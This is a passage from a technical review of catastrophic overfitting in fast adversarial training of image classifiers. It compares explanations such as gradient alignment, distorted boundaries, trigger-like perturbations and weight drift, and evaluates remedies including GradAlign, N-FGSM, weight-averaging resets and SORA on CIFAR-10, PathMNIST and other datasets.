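Plain FGSM perturbations always lie at corners of the ball. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network learns to resist only those corner perturbations, and that a random start helps by supplying perturbations from the interior. This would also explain the failure at 16/255, because a step of 2ε pushes every pixel value to the edge of the ball, wherever it starts.

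Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by moving every final perturbation to a corner during PGD-10 training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10 training. Training only on corners is evidently harmless when the corner is found using several steps.

They proposed that the random start works by making perturbations shorter, which keeps them in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. For step sizes up to 2ε, the mean squared change per pixel value is

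ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, FGSM with a random start produces perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 7.1/255 per coordinate, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM. With α = 2ε the size is exactly ε, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness, and got 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start. Both results used early stopping.

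The random start mostly shifts catastrophic overfitting to larger perturbation radii rather than preventing it. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255 and random-start FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 random-start FGSM also ended at 0% robust accuracy. Longer training can cause the collapse at smaller radii.

### Loss of local linearity

To measure how nearly linear the loss is around each image, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient there with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine of the angle between the two:

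E[cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))].

It is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball, and close to 0 if the gradients point in unrelated directions.

In one experiment, an 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Until epoch 23, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one attack step was almost as good as many. Then, within an epoch, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

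The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The filter reduces gradient alignment through the ReLU units, which pass a gradient back only when their input is positive. On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, but slight noise made nearly half of them positive, so the gradient came from different parts of the image. Suppose the filter covers 100 patches with equal weights, and 4 patches are active on the clean image, 50 on the noisy image and 2 on both. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

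### Distorted decision boundaries

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) examines predictions along the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. A collapsed network often classifies both ends correctly but misclassifies points between them. Similarly, the loss in the earlier one-coordinate example peaks between the two ends, and FGSM's single step goes past the peak.

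The measure of this distortion is the share of images, among those the network classifies correctly at both ends of the line, that it misclassifies at one or more of 100 points tested along the line. In a 200-epoch run of random-start FGSM at 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, together with the collapse. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned. After about epoch 72, the network collapsed again and never recovered. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES never showed distortion.

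The temporary recovery strengthens the link between distortion and vulnerability, because the two rose and fell together. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021, a separate work with a similar title) also found that small perturbations fool a collapsed network more easily than large ones do. The risk of collapse also differs between images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by gradient size, and the networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first as the step size increased.

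Kim and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method that tests a few points along the FGSM line and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. With three test points, it had 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 200 epochs and took 3.9 hours. PGD-7 had 39.4% accuracy and took 11.1 hours. De Jorge and colleagues later found that Kim's method still collapsed in some settings.

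### Trigger-like perturbations

A backdoored network behaves normally unless an image contains a trigger, a pattern that makes the network predict a class the attacker has chosen. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that FGSM perturbations become weak triggers for the correct class. This extends the idea of label leaking from individual perturbations to patterns shared across a class.

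They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, twice the usual size. During random-start FGSM training, they kept a running average of the sign patterns for each class and penalised the network when an image's pattern was close to its class average. Final accuracy under PGD-50 was 21.0% with the penalty and 0% without it. The penalised network reached 14.8% under AutoAttack, but the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 80.8% to 73.3%. These results suggest that shared patterns play a part, though the penalty could also have stabilised training in some other way.

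Other measurements fit the account less well. In collapsed networks, the sign patterns for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is odd if those patterns encode the class. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that gradients run through a separate adversarial pathway. They also accept that, for one of the two training methods they studied, class-specific triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation. Patterns within a class were also less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training.

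The comparison did lead to some useful treatments. Fine-tuning on clean images for one epoch, a standard way to remove a backdoor, restored collapsed networks, but they tended to collapse again when adversarial training continued. Zhao and colleagues also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three of their random-start FGSM runs stable at 16/255, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.7%.

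### Weight drift

Pan examined the collapse through the weights instead of the images. The experiment retrained an 18-layer network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and saved it every 100 batches along with a running average of its weights. After each batch, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w.

The latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of this average, so it reacts slowly to a sudden change.

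Across three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In the run that Pan followed most closely, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The PGD-10 accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan had to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics before evaluating these weights, because averaged weights with outdated statistics perform no better than chance.

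An interpolation test then compared the averaged and current weights along a straight line,

w(t) = w̄ + t(w − w̄), with t going from 0 to 1.

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines that led to collapsed weights, the training loss was no lower at the collapsed end, but PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, with a sharp bend at t between 0.6 and 0.8.

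Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. This conclusion calls for caution because the training used heavy label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class less than full confidence. At the strength used, the usual form of smoothing keeps the loss on ten classes above about 1.44 even for a perfect fit, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. Relative changes in the loss may therefore look small even when FGSM accuracy changes a lot.

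The other problem is the model's main assumption about the cause of the drift. Pan treats the drift as noise without a persistent direction, so averaging would cancel most of it. But Pan acknowledges that drift under plain FGSM, the method with the most detailed measurements, does have a persistent direction and eventually shifts the average too.

More frequent checkpoints revealed a warning period of 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, during which the cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Images that the network had classified by a narrow margin lost their robustness first, and the order was similar in a second, independently trained network.

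The result is gradient masking. During the collapse, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although PGD-10 broke the network. An attack with small steps can therefore miss the failure if it takes too few of them to reach the errors.

### How the explanations fit together

Low gradient alignment and distorted boundaries are closely related descriptions of the same curved loss surface. If the loss rises and then falls along the FGSM line, its gradient must change direction inside the ball. Kim and colleagues made this connection and suggested that improving alignment works because it limits distortion.

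Trigger-like patterns are compatible with that geometry and would explain how the network classifies the full FGSM step correctly while remaining vulnerable to perturbations closer to the image. Weight drift can also fit, because it concerns why training does not undo the bend once it appears. When FGSM stops finding damaging perturbations, the loss on FGSM examples no longer reflects most of the damage that other perturbations can do.

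The trigger and drift accounts differ on what starts the collapse. If the network learns triggers because they make FGSM examples easier to classify, the training loss should be lower after the collapse. Pan found no such decrease at the collapsed end of the interpolation, though label smoothing may have hidden part of it. Repeating the interpolation test without label smoothing would help decide between the two accounts.

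Gradient alignment has the strongest causal evidence of the four, because directly raising it prevents the collapse in many settings. Low alignment still may not be the first cause, since penalizing shared patterns or outlying weights also prevents the collapse, and any of these interventions might work by smoothing the loss surface.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measure into a regulariser called GradAlign. It adds

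λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

to the FGSM training loss, with a new random η each time. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so the network can't satisfy it just by making the gradients smaller. Its drawback is cost. To reduce a penalty that already contains a gradient, training has to differentiate through that gradient, which made each run about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

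On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts, compared with 45.1% for random-start FGSM and 50.0% for PGD-10 training. At 16/255, the accuracies were 28.9%, 0.0% and 33.2%, respectively. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, about the same drop as for other robust networks, so gradient masking does not explain the gains.

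GradAlign is less dependable than the first results suggested, and its weight λ needs tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best value rose from 0.2 at a radius of 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255, and the collapse returned when λ was too small. De Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for a wider network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at radii of 6/255 or more. Zhao and colleagues found that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, although the original paper had reported success in every run at that radius.

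### Noise-FGSM

De Jorge and colleagues returned to random starts but treated the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise of up to k to each pixel value, with k = 2ε by default. The noisy image may lie outside the usual ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the noisy image.
3. Take one FGSM step of size ε from there.
4. Train on the result without clipping it back to the ball around the original image.

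Without clipping, a pixel value can move by up to 24/255 at ε = 8/255. Clipping after strong noise would undo much of the FGSM step and leave a mostly random perturbation.

The method uses no more ascent steps than plain FGSM and takes about a third of GradAlign's training time. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it reached 48.1% accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts, the same as GradAlign in the paper's tests. It also avoided collapse at larger radii, but PGD-10 training remained more robust, by a margin that grew with the radius.

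N-FGSM avoids the collapse with larger perturbations than plain FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by shortening perturbations. If the noise is uniform on [−k, k] with k = 2ε and unrelated to the sign of the gradient, the root-mean-square change per pixel value at ε = 8/255 is √(k²/3 + ε²), or about 12/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM, which collapses. De Jorge and colleagues found that networks trained with N-FGSM had smooth loss surfaces, similar to those produced by GradAlign, and suggested that strong noise regularises the surface indirectly. Shorter steps may still help plain FGSM, but they can't be the only way to prevent the collapse.

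The noise has to be strong enough for the step size. With noise magnitude k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. The default settings also failed in a few cases. A wider network needed k = 4ε at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and a smaller FGSM step at ε = 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN.

### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images after every epoch. If accuracy falls more than 8 points below its previous best, the method resets the model to the averaged weights and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. The training protocol already included the validation test, so the resets add no forward or backward passes.

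The threshold is based on observed runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points. A threshold that is too high can trigger the reset too late. On one seed, the run with a threshold of 8 points ended at 50.6% AutoAttack accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

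The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights deteriorate too. The final AutoAttack accuracy was only 38.3%, about what the averaged weights achieve without resets. Pan therefore combined the reset with a stronger one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. This needs a third forward pass per batch. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the best faster methods and about 2 for PGD training.

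On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the base method collapsed in two of four runs without the reset and in none of four with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training scored 50.49% with weight averaging and 44.33% without it, so averaging has substantial benefits beyond preventing catastrophic overfitting. Under the same protocol, GradAlign scored 47.99% and N-FGSM scored 47.77%.

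These averages are limited evidence about the reset's effect, because the reset acted in only one of the four guarded runs. One seed that collapsed without the guard did not collapse with it, even though no reset took place. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and can change which seeds collapse. Zero collapses in four runs is also statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

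The best evidence for the reset is therefore the one run it visibly rescued, and a control on the same seed. Resetting that run at a fixed epoch, without the validation test, gave 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan also reports 27.15% on CIFAR-100 over four seeds and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet over three, both better than the other fast methods tested. The reset never triggered in those runs, so the results come from the base method.

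The guard can detect a loss of robustness only if it appears on the validation images. In one unguarded run, PGD-10 accuracy on those images stayed high to the end while the network lost its robustness on the test set, so the guard would not have triggered a reset.

### Larger radii and robust starting points

A second ascent step makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with PGD-2 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Robust accuracy averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 14 points, a sign that only some runs collapsed. Results were similar on SVHN at 12/255, averaging 14.3% with a standard deviation of 13 points. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 raised the averages to 29.8% on CIFAR-10 and 31.3% on SVHN and made results consistent across runs.

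Step size may explain this. Their PGD-2 training used steps of ε/2, so at a radius of 16/255 each step was 8/255, the same size as the single step at which plain FGSM collapses. PGD-10 used steps of 3.2/255 at that radius and reached 33.2% without collapsing. De Jorge and colleagues also saw PGD-2 collapse at large radii.

Whether FGSM collapses also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 in experiments by Andriushchenko and Flammarion or by de Jorge and colleagues. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM collapsed and plain FGSM did not, while de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite. Chance may account for some of the difference, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their runs over several seeds.

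Practitioners can also fine-tune a robust pretrained network with a one-step attack instead of training from scratch, but the experiments above suggest that a robust starting point would not be enough to prevent collapse. Plain FGSM networks are already fairly robust and have highly aligned gradients just before they collapse. The network that Kim and colleagues followed regained its robustness and then lost it again. When Pan removed the limits on resets in plain FGSM training, the guard acted 68 times in 100 epochs.

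None of these runs started from a network already made robust by multi-step training, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Such a network might have a smoother loss surface, and a short fine-tuning run might end before a collapse begins. Testing the network after each epoch with an attack of at least ten steps would reveal most collapses in time to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

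## Perturbation radius, step size and decay

In adversarial training, the radius ε, the step size α and the number of ascent steps k control how the input is perturbed, while the learning rate controls how the weights are updated. Papers sometimes use these names and symbols differently. A caption by Mądry and colleagues uses "training step size" for the learning rate, and Croce and Hein write η for the step size and α for the weight of a momentum term.

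### Reach and precision

An attack with k steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most kα. If it starts from the clean image, kα = ε is enough to get to the edge of the ε-ball. If it starts from a random point, it may need kα = 2ε, because a pixel value can start at one edge while the gradient points towards the other.

The usual CIFAR-10 training setting takes 7 steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, in units of 1/255. The steps can move a pixel's perturbation by at most 14, but the allowed range from −8 to +8 is 16 wide. If the gradient for a pixel value is always positive, a perturbation that starts between −8 and −6 cannot reach +8. A uniform random start falls in that interval one time in eight. These perturbations still end between 6 and 8, and the average over all starts is 7.875, so on a linear loss the attack achieves about 98% of the possible increase.

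When the reach is below 2ε, a share 1 − kα/(2ε) of random starts falls short. The table applies this formula to settings with a radius of 8. The PGD-2 and PGD-10 rows list comparison methods that Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trained alongside their own in *SORA* (2026).

| Attack | Step size | Steps | Reach | Starts that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 in 8 |
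| PGD-2, training | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 2 |
| PGD-7, training | 2 | 7 | 14 | 1 in 8 |
| PGD-10, training | 2 | 10 | 20 | none |
| PGD-20, testing | 2 | 20 | 40 | none |

With the MNIST setting of 40 steps of 0.01 in a radius of 0.3, the attack can move a pixel by up to 0.4. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white and can move in only one direction, so their allowed range is about 0.3 wide and the attack can cross it. Pixels that can move in both directions have a range of up to 0.6, which the attack can't always cross.

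The step size also limits how precisely an attack can maximize the loss. A signed step moves every pixel value by α, however small its gradient is. Mądry and colleagues chose signed steps because they make the step size easier to set, but a pixel value that moves in jumps of α may never land on a peak of the loss. If the step size is fixed, a smaller α makes the attack more precise but requires more steps to cover the same distance.

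### Decay within an attack

Decay means shrinking the step as the attack proceeds. In the earlier one-coordinate example, with a loss of 30 − (δ − 3)² and a radius of 8, fixed steps of 2 end up alternating between δ = 2 and δ = 4. Halving the step to 1 then reaches the peak at 3 from either point. Starting from the lower edge, a fixed step of 1 would need 11 steps to reach the peak, while five steps of 2 followed by one step of 1 need only six.

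Near a smooth peak, the loss falls below its maximum in proportion to the squared distance from the peak, so halving the step size cuts the remaining gap in loss to roughly a quarter. Step-size decay makes no difference where the loss keeps rising all the way to the perturbation radius.

Auto-PGD, the version of PGD inside AutoAttack, halves the step according to how well the attack is going. Croce and Hein start with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball, and review it at a series of checkpoints. The attack halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

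- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving, the attack returns to the best point it has found. The checkpoints fall at fractions pⱼ of the total number of iterations, with p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

In a 100-iteration run, the attack can halve its step size at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval leaves time to explore with large steps. If the attack halves the step every time, a step that started at 16/255 ends at a sixteenth of one brightness level.

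In the one-coordinate example without momentum, steps of 16 move the pixel value from edge to edge. Steps of 8 then move it between 0 and 8, and steps of 4 between 0 and 4. Only half of these steps raise the loss, so the attack halves the step at each of the first three checkpoints. Steps of 2 then move the value between 4 and 2 without raising the loss. The attack halves the step again at the fourth checkpoint, iteration 70, and soon reaches the peak with a step of 1. This is very slow for a single peak, but large early steps are more useful when the ball contains many peaks far apart.

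The momentum term carries over a quarter of the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the attack moves to

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)).

Momentum damps reversals but does not replace step-size decay. With momentum and a fixed step of 2, the pixel value moves from 0 to 2, 4 and 3, and then away from the peak again to 2.75 and 4.19.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models, giving every attack the same number of iterations. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The fixed-step version that was most often the best used momentum and steps of ε/4, and left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD. With two other losses, the gap was about one to two points. A well-chosen fixed step is therefore nearly as good as Auto-PGD on average.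 Most of the models on which Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and on those a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

Later attacks have kept the halving rule. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) changes the search direction but uses the same starting step and two conditions. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still evaluates with AutoAttack and notes that the number of iterations is the only setting left to choose.

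These comparisons all use attacks on networks that were already trained, so they do not show that decay improves training. Auto-PGD's rule would also behave differently in a ten-step training attack. Its checkpoints would be at most three steps apart, and a single step that failed to raise the loss would be enough to halve the step size.

Settling on the peak would remove an error in the weight's derivative, which is a reason to expect some benefit. In the version of the example where a weight w sets the position of the peak, the correct derivative with respect to w is zero, but it is −2 at δ = 2 and +2 at δ = 4. Errors of opposite sign may largely cancel over a batch, though, so the benefit could be small.

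### Changing the attack during training

The attack can also change from one epoch to another, separately from any shrinking of the steps within a single attack. In *PDA* (progressive data augmentation), Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a radius that rises and then falls: 0, ε/3, ε/2, ε, ε/2, ε/3, 0. They argued that starting with small perturbations makes the task easier to learn, and that returning to small ones smooths the decision boundary and helps clean accuracy.

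Their method also includes a decay factor λ, but it shrinks the perturbation rather than the step:

δʲ = (1 − λ)δʲ⁻¹ + (ε/k) · g/‖g‖₂,

where g is the input gradient. The method adds each new δ to the already perturbed image and updates the weights after every ascent step. Without decay, three steps in the same direction would move the image by ε/3, 2ε/3 and ε, or 2ε altogether. Here ε sets the scale of the perturbation but is not a strict radius.

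On CIFAR-10, one PDA network scored 89.6% on clean images and 44.9% under PGD-20 at 8/255. A network trained with five PGD steps of 1/255 scored 87.6% and 44.8%. At 12/255 the gap widened, with PDA at 33.9% and PGD training at 28.0%. But the PGD training attack could reach only 5/255, so it is a weak comparison for tests at 8/255 and 12/255. On a wider network, PDA scored 48.1% and PGD-10 training scored 47.0%.

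None of these experiments isolates the effect of the schedule or the decay, since PDA differs from PGD training in several other ways. Yu and colleagues also tried one to six ascent steps and chose three. Each step had size ε/k, so adding steps also made each one shorter, and the test cannot separate the effect of step count from that of step size.

The same problem affects any schedule that increases the step count. Going from two steps of 4/255 to eight steps of 4/255 raises the reach from 8/255 to 32/255, while shrinking the eight steps to 1/255 keeps it at 8/255. The two eight-step versions are therefore different training attacks.

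Training can also add steps only when necessary. Teymourian and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Li and colleagues that trains with a one-step attack and switches to PGD when accuracy under PGD drops. Checking for that drop takes most of the extra time, so Teymourian and colleagues suggest using a faster warning signal they developed for one-step training.

### Step size in one-step training

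Unlike a one-step attack, a multi-step attack can return to a peak after overshooting it. In the one-coordinate example, the best single step from the clean image is 3. Any step shorter than 6 still makes the image harder to classify, and any longer step makes it easier.

Real networks can be just as sensitive to step size. In *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed a one-step method that varies the step around a standard size. On CIFAR-10, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 45.9% at a standard size of 7/255 to 48.5% at 10/255, the best setting, but catastrophic overfitting reduced it to 0.01% at 12/255.

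Teymourian and colleagues call the underlying problem epsilon overfitting, in which the network learns to resist perturbations of the size used in training but remains vulnerable to other sizes. They trained a network with plain FGSM until it collapsed, then tested it with FGSM at other radii. Accuracy was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255, so the smallest of these perturbations did the most damage. When they changed the training radius, the peak in FGSM accuracy moved with it.

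This is closely related to the distorted boundaries that Kim and colleagues found between an image and its FGSM counterpart. The new claim is that a large perturbation of fixed size causes the distortion, and that varying the perturbation prevents it. This claim would explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse even though its perturbations are longer.

The Euclidean length of independent noise on 3,072 pixel values is the same to within about 1% from one draw to the next. Strong noise therefore mainly varies how far each pixel value moves relative to the others, and hardly varies the overall length.

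### PertAlign

To detect the problem early, Teymourian and colleagues measure how much the gradient turns during the attack step. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η + δ, y)),

where η is the random start and δ the FGSM step. Training already computes the first gradient to make the attack. It gets the second by extending the backward pass for the weight update to the input. The measure therefore costs almost nothing. Gradient alignment, by contrast, needs an extra gradient.

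For small steps, 1 − PertAlign is approximately r²/2, where r is the length of the gradient's change perpendicular to the original gradient, divided by the original gradient's length. A change that only makes the gradient longer or shorter does not affect PertAlign. In the one-coordinate example, the slope falls from 6 at δ = 0 to 2 at δ = 2, but the cosine stays at 1 because both slopes are positive.

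In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment began to fall at about the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign took less computation but gave no earlier warning. The 50-batch gap is about an eighth of an epoch, which is enough time to change the attack if the method can respond automatically.

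### SORA's adaptive step

SORA, short for second-order adaptive, responds by shortening the attack step when the loss bends. It uses the ratio

r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁,

where g is the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The denominator is the slope of the loss along the step direction at the start, and the numerator is the slope along the same direction at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

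α* = α/(1 − r).

In the one-coordinate example, a trial step of 2 reduces the slope from 6 to 2. Then r = 1/3 and α* = 2/(2/3) = 3, which is the distance to the peak. A trial step of 8 gives a slope of −10 and also leads to α* = 3. If r is 1 or more, the slope is not falling and there is no peak ahead, so the method uses the largest step it allows.

The training procedure simplifies this formula. For each batch, SORA does the following:

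1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to each pixel value and compute the gradient there.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result to valid pixel values, but not to the ball around the original image.
4. Run one backward pass to obtain both the weight gradient and g′, and update the weights.
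5. Update a running average of r, giving the new batch a weight of 0.05, and set α* to 0.02/(1 − r) or 2ε, whichever is smaller.

SORA estimates a step size on earlier batches and applies it to the next one. This assumes that the weights change little in between and that the loss becomes curved for most images at the same time.

Replacing α with the constant 0.02, or 5.1/255, makes the formula a rule of thumb. In the one-coordinate example, it would give a step of 7.65 after the trial step of 2 and a step of 1.9 after the trial step of 8, although the peak is at 3. The formula still shortens the step as the slope falls. With a radius of 8/255, α* stays at its cap of 16/255 until the average r drops below 0.68.

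On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at the cap except in a few early batches, so SORA used random steps but hardly adapted them. At the cap, a pixel value can move by up to 24/255, the same maximum as in N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, the step changed constantly.

An ablation on PathMNIST suggests that SORA's success there comes from its adaptive step size rather than from randomness. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 45.6% for the full method, 45.4% without random sampling of the steps, and 17.2% without the adaptive step size. This weakens the claim that variety in the perturbations prevents collapse, at least on this dataset.

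### Results with fixed settings

Teymourian and colleagues used the same three SORA settings on every dataset. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, for an 18-layer residual network. The radius is 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale kidney-cell images, and 8/255 for the other datasets. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | SORA | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
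|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9 / 43.8 | 79.1 / 44.0 | 79.4 / 46.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.7 / 21.6 | 53.4 / 21.8 | 53.6 / 22.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.3 / 15.4 | 44.7 / 15.8 | – |
| ImageNet-100 | 57.3 / 18.6 | 49.4 / 15.5 | – |
| PathMNIST | 84.9 / 35.5 | 74.9 / 1.9 | 77.6 / 50.7 |
| TissueMNIST | 58.9 / 47.1 | 57.5 / 48.2 | 57.8 / 48.6 |

SORA performs about as well as N-FGSM on the familiar datasets, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Its large advantage over N-FGSM is on PathMNIST, though it is still 15 points less robust there than PGD-10 training. The ImageNet-100 result comes from a single run, while most of the others are averages of three.

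Other one-step methods are sometimes more robust than SORA. On Tiny ImageNet with a wide residual network, SORA scored 14.3% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.6%. On PathMNIST with a SENet-18 network, SORA scored 34.8%, compared with 39.9% for ELLE, a method that penalises departures from a linear loss between nearby points.

### Other adaptive step sizes

SORA uses one step-size limit for the whole batch, whereas earlier methods chose a step size for each image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* gives shorter steps to images with large gradients, which are the most prone to collapse. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, this method kept 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 37.3% under AutoAttack, and it collapsed on PathMNIST.

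The adaptive-similarity method of Zhao, Ding and colleagues addresses the random start rather than the loss surface, because noise that points against the gradient partly cancels the attack step. With random-start FGSM at a radius of 8/255, they measured an average perturbation of 6/255 for steps of 8/255 and 6.875/255 for steps of 10/255. The earlier reach calculation gives the same averages. Against a network trained with TRADES, attacks with these step sizes succeeded 42.4% and 45.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 48.5% for plain FGSM.

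Their method lengthens the step when the noise opposes the gradient's sign pattern and shortens it when the two agree:

α = (1 − βs) · α₀, with β = 0.04 and α₀ = 10/255.

The similarity score s is the sum of two standardised measures, the cosine between the noise and the sign pattern and the negative of the distance between them. The two measures nearly coincide for uniform noise, so s typically lies between about −2 and 2, and the step changes by no more than about 8%. The raw differences behind s are also tiny, because the cosine is usually within 0.02 of zero on a CIFAR-10 image if the noise is independent of the gradient.

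The apparent benefit of the adjustment is therefore surprisingly large. PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.6% with β = 0 to 48.5% with β = 0.04, then fell to 47.6% with β = 0.06. The paper gives no spread across repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the gain. With β = 0.20, accuracy collapsed to 0.7%. At that setting, any image with s below −1 gets a step longer than 12/255, the standard step size that also caused a collapse.

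The method reached 44.7% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.3% for N-FGSM and 45.6% for PGD-10 training. Zhao, Ding and colleagues criticise N-FGSM for allowing perturbations of 24/255, but their own formula does not clip perturbations to the ball and allows about 18/255. They did not test the method on medical images, and Teymourian and colleagues cite it but do not test it. The method's step does not depend on curvature, so it would not shorten if the loss began to curve.

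### Settings that transfer between datasets

The radius defines which attacks a network should withstand, so it has to suit the images. Teymourian and colleagues lowered it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST to keep the perturbations hard to see. Tuning the radius to improve a score would change the task.

Multi-step settings transfer fairly well. Ten steps of size 2/255 gave 47% to 51% AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST across four architectures. TRADES was less reliable on this dataset. A TRADES weight of 6, which works on CIFAR-10, gave 18.6% accuracy on both clean and attacked images for two of the architectures, the same as always predicting one common class.

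One-step methods need more tuning. On PathMNIST, GradAlign reached at most 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10 across five penalty weights. Halving N-FGSM's attack step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Teymourian and colleagues argue that ELLE also needs different settings for the two datasets, but in their own search a penalty weight of 4,000 was a reasonable compromise. It gave 43.1% on PathMNIST and 44.3% on CIFAR-10, each within about a point of the best result in the search. A long search can also cancel the compute advantage of one-step training, since five or six one-step runs take about as many passes as one PGD-10 run.

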